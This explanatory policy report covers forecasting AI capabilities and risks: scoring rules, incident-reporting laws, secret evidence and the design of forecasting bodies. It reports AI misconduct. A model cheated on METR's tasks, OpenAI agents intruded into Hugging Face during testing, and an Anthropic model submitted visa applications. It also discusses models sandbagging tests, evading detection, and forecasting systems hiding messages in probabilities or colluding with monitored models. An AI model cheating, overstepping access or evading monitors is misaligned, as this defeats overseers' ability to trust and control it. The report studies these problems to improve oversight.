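METR designed its time horizon to avoid a fixed maximum score. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Success generally becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

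The result depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended (METR, 2026). METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

A simplified example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Suppose its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds half the time and its horizon is eight hours. If the tester discards the three cheating attempts, the model has solved five tasks out of seven, which is odds of 2.5 to 1, and its horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are 4 to 1 and the horizon is 32 hours. If the odds instead halve only when the task length quadruples,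 the three horizons are eight, 50 and 128 hours. No task in the example takes longer than eight hours, so the larger figures depend heavily on how quickly the odds are assumed to fall as tasks get longer.

METR's actual results in June 2026 were even further apart:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
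| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

The choice of scoring rule makes as much difference to a forecaster as one and a half to nearly three years of progress. Horizons would take about 18 months to grow from 11.3 hours to 270 if they doubled every four months, and about 32 months if they doubled every seven.

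Attempts in which a model cheats can reasonably be counted as failures or as successes. The usual rule counts them as failures, because cheating doesn't show that the model can do the task. But the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule may underestimate it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with a skill that matters for security, but not the software engineering skill that the tasks were meant to measure. A body that asked forecasters to predict next year's time horizon would have to choose a rule before they answered.

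METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may well be correct, but a forecaster who extrapolates the trend and then cites METR's judgement as separate confirmation has partly counted the trend twice.

### How late incidents come to light

OpenAI's agents began their intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) dates OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July. OpenAI therefore took nine days to identify the likely source of the attack, and outsiders learned of it a day later.

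Other cases took much longer. An AI incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened on 18 June. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during testing in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October, at least four months after the May applications.

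A forecaster who counted these cases on 31 August would have known about only one of the three. The latest months will nearly always look safer than they were, because some of their incidents haven't come out yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections, and they use past reporting delays to estimate how many recent cases are still missing. This kind of estimate is called a nowcast. A nowcast of AI incidents would require the dates when many incidents happened, were discovered and were disclosed. Three cases are far too few, and they probably understate the problem, because an incident that nobody ever discloses has no measurable delay.

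Better safeguards can also raise the incident count, since a company that monitors its models more closely will find more incidents. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A body that saw only the number of incidents could not tell a safer model from one that was better at evading detection, so it would also need to know how closely each company was monitoring its models.

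### What the law requires companies to report

Several laws and bills would make the companies disclose evidence sooner, but mostly to a regulator. The table shows the status of each in early December 2026, along with the voluntary alternative.

| Route | Status | What companies report | To whom and when | What a forecasting body would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | State emergency office; incidents within 15 days of discovery, summaries usually every three months | Published safety frameworks and anonymised yearly summaries |
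| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | A state office, within 72 hours | Published safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Serious incidents, and documents on request | The EU's AI Office; incidents without undue delay | Little, without an agreement with the Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Critical safety incidents, and catastrophic risk from internal use | Commerce Department; incidents within 72 hours, risk summaries periodically | Redacted audits, reports on released models and a public register of developers |
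| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | Incidents and dangerous capabilities, including those of internal models | Commerce Department, within seven days of discovery | Only what Commerce shared |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges | Whatever the company agrees to show | The evaluator, possibly every day | Only what the contract allows |

The state laws leave out many incidents that a forecaster would want to know about. IFP says that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Incidents without such harm are more common and may show how a harmful one could happen. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups with the other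 two.

Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Their bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would treat loss of control as reportable whether or not it caused injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. The largest developers would also have to give a licensed independent verifier access to unredacted records at any time. This would probably produce better evidence about internal models than any other route in the table. But PolicyRisk (2026), a site that tracks legislation, says the bill would exempt Commerce's copies of the assessment reports from freedom of information requests, so outside forecasters couldn't obtain them that way.

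A clause in the AI Incident Reporting Act, quoted by IFP, would require companies to report an internal model that shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. Most incident laws don't cover this. Such reports could provide warning of faster progress before anything had gone wrong. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours and could share reports with intelligence agencies.

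A third bill shows that a definition can exclude the event that prompted the bill. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

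None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trahan is already rewriting hers. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would require more incident reporting, add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In the meantime, the White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that in October it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for these disclosures.

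Reporting deadlines can shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after discovering it, so a 72-hour rule would not have made it disclose sooner. In the Medicare case, the effect of a deadline depends on when the developer discovered the incident. If it did so within a week, a seven-day deadline would have required a report to the authorities by 2 July, 70 days before the Australian government heard of the incident. If it took until September, the deadline would have made almost no difference.

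A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for risks. GovAI warned in 2023 that reporting could discourage developers from running tests that might reveal risks, and suggested assurances about how officials would use the results. A forecasting body could partly guard against this by asking each company to list the tests it had run, along with the results, so that the body could see if a company had stopped testing for a dangerous capability.

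Evaluators who work inside a company could notice such gaps. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. IFP wants the American testing centre to place its own staff in the companies too. An embedded evaluator could follow internal models from week to week without waiting for an incident. But a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation, and Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as developers have more to lose from being transparent.

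The terms of access matter just as much. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review and that it's reasonable for developers to check for trade secrets. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A forecasting body with the same contract might see excellent evidence but be unable to publish a forecast based on it.

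A law could give the body a firmer right to the evidence. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, and Congress could add a forecasting body as a recipient in the same way. The body would also need companies to report on their internal models on fixed dates, because a company with no incidents to report may still have made a lot of progress.

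## Forecasting from secret evidence

Even if a forecasting body had a legal right to see the companies' evidence, some facts would never reach it. It would also often have to publish a numerical forecast without the facts behind it, because those facts would help rivals or attackers.

### What secrecy does to a forecast

Trade secrets mostly make a forecast less precise. Suppose the best public model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and outsiders know only that the developer's internal models are between two and eight months ahead. If horizons double every four months, the internal models' horizon could be anywhere from 23 to 64 hours. A forecaster can honestly publish that range, but it is little help to a ministry that plans to act once the horizon reaches 40 hours.

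State secrets are more likely to bias a forecast in one direction, because officials choose what to release. Suppose a government secretly tests 100 models and finds 30 of them dangerous. It announces 63 of the 70 reassuring results and six of the 30 alarming ones. A forecaster relying on these announcements will conclude that about 9% of models are dangerous, when the true figure is 30%. The forecaster could correct for this by knowing how officials chose the results, but governments seldom explain that. A company that publishes only its flattering test scores creates the same bias.

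Deception is worse, since it can make a forecaster confident of something false. Say there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a certain cyberattack, and a test detects the ability nine times out of ten without ever raising a false alarm. If the model doesn't deliberately underperform, failing the test lowers the chance that it has the ability to about 2%. But if a capable model would deliberately underperform half the time, the chance after a failed test is 12%. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. A company could cause the same error by submitting a weakened version of its model, and a state could cause the opposite error by exaggerating its capabilities.

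### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, Soviet secrecy and boasting made it harder for the United States to estimate the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, in August 1957. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the country since 1956, but the flights were infrequent and missed most of it.

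Analysts therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build. In August 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint and usually secret judgement of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In public, the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 Soviet ICBMs by 1961 against 70 American ones, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he couldn't publish the U-2 photographs without admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace.

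In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. As more film came in, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers from 50–100 in June 1961 to 10–25 in September. Historians usually put the true number at about four. In October a deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American nuclear superiority without mentioning satellites. The government kept the Corona photographs secret until 1995, so for more than 30 years the public had no better evidence for the corrected estimate than for the mistaken one it replaced.

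Much of the error came from predicting what the Soviet Union would build based on what it could build. Someone forecasting AI progress could easily make the same mistake. The number of chips a company owns limits how large a model it can train this year, but the company may use most of them to serve customers.

### Why a developer or state refuses inspection

The Soviet Union could have ended the uncertainty by letting Americans count its missiles, but this would also have shown them how few there were and where to strike them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many arms control agreements that would have benefited both sides. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

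A simplified example shows how their model works. State B promises not to build a military AI system, and in return receives concessions worth 5 points. Each month of secretly building the system would reduce B's payoff by 1 point and have a 20% chance of success. Success would leave B 20 points better off than if the agreement had collapsed without B getting the system. A month of cheating therefore has an expected gain of 0.2 × 20 − 1, or 3 points. B loses the 5 points if monitors catch the project or if it succeeds, because success would reveal the system to everyone. If monitors catch an unfinished project with probability *t* each month, the expected loss is 5 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*). This reaches 3 points when *t* is 50%, so weaker monitoring won't deter B.

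Now suppose monitoring would also show the other state, A, how B trains its civilian models. If monitoring good enough to catch 40% of cheating would teach A so much that it preferred to copy the methods and race ahead, B would need *t* to stay below 40%. A needs *t* to be at least 50%, so no level of monitoring would work. Coe and Vaynman find that without this side effect, the two states could always agree on some level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat.

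How bad the conflict is depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing being monitored. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on putting it into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more to enforce the second ban. A giant AI training run resembles production, since it needs a large data centre that draws a lot of power. Adapting a finished model for cyberattacks is closer to weapons work. The research notes that would most help a forecaster predict the next model are often also the ones competitors would most like to read.

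The historical evidence fits the theory fairly well. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in the 1990s because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American analysts still concluded in 2002 that the programmes continued. They relied almost entirely on presumption, reasoning that a state so skilled at concealment would leave little direct evidence. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Governments had other reasons to refuse such agreements, and it is hard to say how much the fear of inspections mattered in each case.

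A forecasting body could interpret refusals of access more carefully than the analysts of 2002 did. Suppose 90% of developers with a dangerous model would refuse access, but so would 70% of those with only trade secrets to protect. A refusal should raise a forecaster's estimate of the probability that a developer has a dangerous model from 20% to only 24%. The body also needs less access than an arms inspector, because it can publish a wide range when its evidence is poor, whereas an arms agreement may collapse if monitoring is inadequate. But the body would find it just as hard as an inspector does to reassure those it examines that their secrets are safe.

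### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, based at the headquarters of the security service MI5, turns secret intelligence into one of five threat levels, from "low" to "critical". The government has published the level since 2006. Anyone can see whether attacks follow a change in the level, but this is a weak check on the centre's judgement. "Substantial" means that an attack is likely, with no time limit specified, and if no attack happens, the police may have prevented one.

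People with security clearance can check more than the public can. In May 2005, when threat levels were still secret, the centre lowered its assessment of the threat. Six weeks later suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined the secret evidence and reported in 2006 that the decision had not been unreasonable. The public had to trust the committee, but it hadn't made the original judgement.

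Unlike a single threat level, an American National Intelligence Estimate can record disagreement. In June 1961, when the main estimate was still 50–100 Soviet launchers, the intelligence chiefs of the Army and Navy correctly held that there were only a few. The Air Force also dissented, but with a higher number. Readers can therefore learn from a dissent that the evidence is disputed, but not who is correct.

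A dissent can't warn the public if the government leaves it out of what it publishes. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. That month the government released a public paper saying that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. The government didn't publish the bureau's dissent until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

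The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna takes almost the opposite approach. Its stations around the world record shock waves, sound in the oceans and air, and traces of radioactive material. It sends the data and its analyses to all states that have signed the treaty, and lets each decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Although the treaty has never come into force, the monitoring works. When North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, states had the first data within about two hours.

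Widely available data also lets outsiders correct a government. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a Russian bomb test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya had caused a tremor. Seismologists used recordings from several countries to show that the tremor came from under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and the CIA later dropped the suspicion.

| Practice | What outsiders receive | What they can check | What they can't check |
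|---|---|---|---|
| British threat level | One of five levels | Whether attacks follow | The intelligence, and whether the police prevented an attack |
| US National Intelligence Estimate | Sometimes a public summary, often years later | Published judgements and dissents against later events | The sources, and whether a summary omits a dissent |
| Test-ban monitoring | Data for all signatory states, and access for many scientists | Where an event happened, how large it was and often what caused it | Very small explosions, and any secret evidence behind a state's verdict |

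A public AI body could copy the test-ban model for chips, data centres and harmless test scores, but not for most dangerous abilities. Unlike a nuclear test, a model learning to write better malware produces no signal that other countries can detect. For those abilities, the body would need something like the threat level, with published dissents and a security-cleared committee to examine the evidence afterwards.

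American agencies recently showed how confusing a conclusion can be when it is published without its evidence. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cyber offices issued the reassurance that the White House later repeated about the AI companies' cryptography discoveries. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat".

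Both statements could be true, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them years later. But the warnings caused confusion, and experts had to point out that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Publishing the probabilities that a widely used method would fail within one year and within ten could have explained the difference without revealing any of the mathematics.

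### AI forecasters inside the laboratories

The economist Jason Abaluck's June 2026 proposal goes furthest in separating a forecast from its evidence. In outline, it would work like this:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems from different frontier models. The laboratories don't know which systems are watching them.
2. The systems read each laboratory's code, training runs and research notes, but can't change anything. They run in a secure environment with no outgoing network connection.
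3. Each system independently estimates the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the laboratory continues as planned.
4. The probabilities leave the secure environment, along with sealed explanations that only regulators may read.
5. If the risk crosses a set threshold, regulators pause the work and people carry out an audit. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low for a fixed period.

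Abaluck wants the questions to be as exact as a betting contract. In one hypothetical example, OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 for general use before 1 June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The system must estimate the probability that, by 1 June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people and that access to GPT-7 contributed substantially to the incident.

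Nobody can test a forecaster on many events like that. Abaluck would therefore first compare the systems with skilled human forecasters on more common events, such as model release dates, the scores of unreleased models and smaller security incidents. Until the systems match the best people, humans would also make forecasts, but less often. The comparison would show whether inside information helps with ordinary questions, though a system could do well on those and still be poor at judging disasters.

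The plan is attractive because it weakens the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe. An agency can erase a forecasting system, whereas a human inspector who has seen a training method will still remember it after leaving the building. Inspectors could therefore see much more without rivals learning much more, provided the laboratory trusts the secure environment.

A published probability can reveal a secret by itself. Suppose five laboratories each have a published 2% risk of causing a serious cyberattack this year, and one laboratory's figure jumps to 12%. Its competitors would then know that it has probably made a breakthrough, and roughly in which field, and thieves would know which laboratory to target.

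The agency could publish just one figure for the whole industry. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack would rise from about 10% to 19%, and outsiders wouldn't know which laboratory was responsible. But each of the other four would know it wasn't responsible, which leaves only four candidates. If there were only two laboratories, the other one would know exactly which was responsible. Delaying or rounding the figure would protect the secret better but make the warning late or vague. Abaluck describes a dashboard of probabilities but doesn't specify that the public could see it. A dashboard for regulators alone would avoid most of this leak but lose most of the public benefit.

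A forecasting system could also hide messages in its probabilities. A probability with four decimal places has about 10,000 possible values, so a system that reported 1,000 such probabilities a day could leak about 1.7 kilobytes daily, enough for a password or a short piece of code. Rounding to whole percentages would halve that, and asking fewer questions would reduce it further. Abaluck worries more that the forecasting systems might collude with the models they monitor, which is one reason to use several systems of different origins.

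A company also has a reason to hide evidence if a high forecast can stop its work. Suppose a pause would cost it $2 billion, and inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering hidden evidence. If they do, the company suffers the pause and a penalty. On average, hiding evidence saves the company money unless the penalty is more than $8 billion. If audits raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty above $2 billion is enough to remove that advantage.

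Abaluck proposes large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability, along with audits to check that the forecasters receive complete information. These measures might deter a company from deleting a file. They would do less to stop researchers from discussing their most sensitive results only in person and never writing them down. Abaluck also expects that some AI models may hide code from the forecasters, and concedes that preventing this entirely is probably impossible.

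It would make sense to try the first four steps before the fifth, so that regulators can learn whether the forecasts are any good before relying on them. But the trial wouldn't show how companies would behave once a pause is possible, so good early results might not last.

### Classified tests under Executive Order 14409

The United States has meanwhile set up a secret system for assessing AI models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted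 partners. The order does not allow these provisions to be used to create a mandatory licence.

The order led to the unpublished testing framework, which the agencies finished by their deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes the lawsuit and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

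NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service. There are good reasons to hide the test tasks themselves, since attackers might learn from published tasks and the tasks could leak into training data.

The organisation of the tests is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that research centres already working for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers, so they could credibly catch technical errors that favour a company. They would be less convincing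 as a check on the government, because they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

The NSA could also publish how many models it tested each quarter, how many crossed the threshold and whether the threshold had changed. A forecaster could extrapolate from those counts without seeing the test tasks. If the agency kept changes to the threshold secret, a rise in the number of models crossing it might mean that models had become more dangerous or only that the standard had become stricter. If few companies took part, the count could reveal which model had crossed the threshold, especially if its developer had just postponed a launch.

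### The dialogue between the United States and China

Neither the US nor China would readily let the other's forecasting systems into its laboratories, since each would suspect a hidden channel for leaking its secrets. Their new dialogue on AI starts with much less than such access. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), China publicly called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

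In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they were also establishing a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Before travelling to China for Trump's third meeting with Xi that year, Bessent said they would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These statements of intent by one side don't establish that the channel was working or that either country had shared a test result.

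The two governments have picked subjects they can discuss openly while giving up relatively little. A country can explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities without revealing how its own models scored, and it can warn others about an incident without sharing the code that caused it. But the scores and the incident details are the most useful information for a forecaster. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

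IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing power without those countries' cooperation. Coe and Vaynman would expect such monitoring to make an agreement easier, as satellites did for several Cold War treaties, because neither side would have to admit inspectors. It would work better for data centres than for software, and the findings would initially be secret. A public body could use them only if an intelligence agency agreed to release them, or if its own staff had clearance and permission to publish a forecast based on evidence they could not show.

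## How evidence becomes a forecast

Once a forecasting body has its evidence, public or secret, its staff must turn it into a number that someone can use and later check. They choose a question relevant to a decision and write rules for judging the answer. Then they gather base rates and trends, ask several people or systems for independent estimates, and combine these into one forecast. They publish the forecast and score it once the answer is known.

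### Writing the question

The claim "AI will soon be dangerous in biology" can't be shown to be wrong, because "soon" has no date and "dangerous" could cover anything from a chatbot that explains a textbook to an epidemic. Starting with a decision makes it easier to write a good forecasting question. Suppose a health ministry is considering a rule that would make sellers of synthetic DNA check who their customers are. It wants to know how likely an AI-assisted attack is over the next two years if a powerful model becomes freely available.

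Abaluck lists five components that a forecast of this kind has to fix. The table applies them to the ministry's question.

| Component | Possible wording | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Before 1 July 2027, a developer lets anyone download a model that beats most virologists on a named laboratory troubleshooting test | Forecasters imagine different models |
| Outcome | At least ten people fall ill from a germ or toxin that someone made on purpose | One forecaster counts a hoax, another only an epidemic |
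| Date | The illnesses occur by 31 December 2028 | The forecast can never be wrong |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world | Some forecasters count only their own country |
| Causal role | A court or health agency finds that the model substantially helped the attacker | One trivial question to a chatbot is enough |

An investigation can take years, so the rules also need a date after which the body stops waiting for a finding, say the end of 2030. If nobody has traced an attack to the model by then, the answer is "no". The forecast is therefore the probability of a confirmed case, which is lower than the probability of an attack, and the ministry needs to know that. If no developer releases such a model, the question lapses and nobody can score it. A body that asks 20 conditional questions, each with a 25% chance that its condition is met, should expect to be able to score about five of them.

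A precisely worded question can also miss what the ministry cares about. An attack that made nine people ill would count as a "no", even though it would still worry the ministry. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on a widely read blog, criticises traders in prediction markets who exploit gaps between a question's wording and its obvious meaning. Asking the same question at several thresholds, such as one, ten and 1,000 illnesses, makes the exact cut-off less important.

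The ministry might then ask how likely an attack is with its new rule and without it. Even accurate answers could mislead it if it tends to bring in the rule when the danger is already high. Suppose AI models have a 50% chance of turning out to be very useful to attackers. If they do, the ministry brings in the rule with 80% probability, and the chance of an attack is 20% with the rule and 30% without. If they don't, the ministry brings in the rule with 20% probability, and the chance of an attack is 2% with the rule and 3% without. The rule cuts the risk by a third in both cases, yet the correct conditional forecasts are about 16% with the rule and 8% without.

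Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving a separate number for each combination of background conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. No human team would work through them all, but an AI system could. At least one company is already trying something similar, though no study has tested how well it works.

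### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters often start with a base rate, or how often similar events have happened before. At least three deliberate biological attacks since 1984 have made ten or more people ill: a religious group's use of salmonella in Oregon, a laboratory worker's poisoning of her colleagues in Texas, and the anthrax letters of 2001. Three attacks in 42 years suggest about a 14% chance of another in a two-year period. But none of the attackers had help from AI, so a forecaster who counted only AI-assisted attacks would start near zero. The choice of which attacks to count can affect the forecast more than anything the forecaster does afterwards.

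When conditions are changing quickly, a trend may be a better guide than a base rate. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by 64 to 216. Extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and a trend in test scores becomes less informative once developers train their models to do well on the test. A trend could help the ministry estimate when a model will pass the troubleshooting test, but not whether anyone will use the model to hurt people.

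Compute-based models estimate how much computing power a future ability will need. Ajeya Cotra's influential *Biological Anchors* model of 2020 estimates how much it would take to match the human brain and when developers could afford it. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than the model's estimate, and available computing power grows fivefold a year, the predicted date moves by only about four years. If growth slows to a doubling every two years, the date moves by about 20 years. No one has shown that a machine with as much computing power as a brain would have the same abilities.

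Expert surveys draw on people who know the technology, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Companies would need time to put such machines to work, but that delay is unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap.

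Trained forecasters have public track records, mostly on questions resolved within about a year. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged those 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It's less clear that superforecasters beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a research review, found surprisingly few studies that compared the two. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The review also rejects the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That comparison involved one project's best method of combining forecasts, so it didn't isolate the forecasters' own skill.

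In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of roughly 12%. Prices respond quickly to news, but markets work badly for distant questions because bets tie up traders' money until the question is settled. Suppose all traders agree that an event has a 10% chance of happening in ten years, and they could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the exchange pays no interest, a contract on the event is worth about 7 cents to them and a contract against it about 61 cents. At any price between 7 and 39 cents, they would expect a new bet on either side to earn less than 4% a year, so the price could stay at 30 cents for years even though every trader thinks the chance is 10%.

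A market's design also affects its accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. A market in which software always quoted a price was more accurate than one in which traders had to find each other. A forecasting body with a few dozen security-cleared experts would probably need such software, since often no two of them would want to trade at the same moment.

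Scenarios such as *AI 2027* help officials see how one event could lead to another and which of their plans would fail. But every added detail makes the story less likely, even if the detail makes it more convincing. If a scenario needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 11% chance.

### Combining three forecasts

Forecasters should write down their numbers and reasons before they discuss them. Otherwise the most senior person may speak first and sway the others, so that three estimates contain little more information than one.

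Suppose three forecasters answer the ministry's question with 5%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 18.3%. Another method converts each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 0.053, 0.111 and 0.667. The geometric mean of these odds, the cube root of their product, is 0.157, which converts back to a probability of 13.6%. A ministry that had decided to act above 15% would act if it used the mean but not if it used the second method.

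The mean makes sense when the forecasters rely on rival theories and the body doesn't know which is right. If it gives each theory a one-third chance, the mean is the probability it should hold. The geometric mean of the odds is often better when each forecaster has a different part of the evidence, because averaging the probabilities then tends to leave the combined forecast too close to 50%. If a discovery doubles every forecaster's odds, the geometric mean doubles too, so the result is the same whether the forecasters update before the body combines their numbers or the body updates the combined number. With the ordinary mean, the first order gives 28% and the second gives 31%.

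For rare disasters, however, one overconfident optimist can dominate the geometric method. If the first forecaster answered one in a million instead of 5%, the geometric method would give 0.4%, while the mean would be 16.7%. A body forecasting catastrophes should therefore probably use the mean as its headline number and publish the individual forecasts beside it. It should choose the rule before anyone sees the forecasts, or critics will suspect it of picking the result it liked.

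### Scoring, and why it fails for rare disasters

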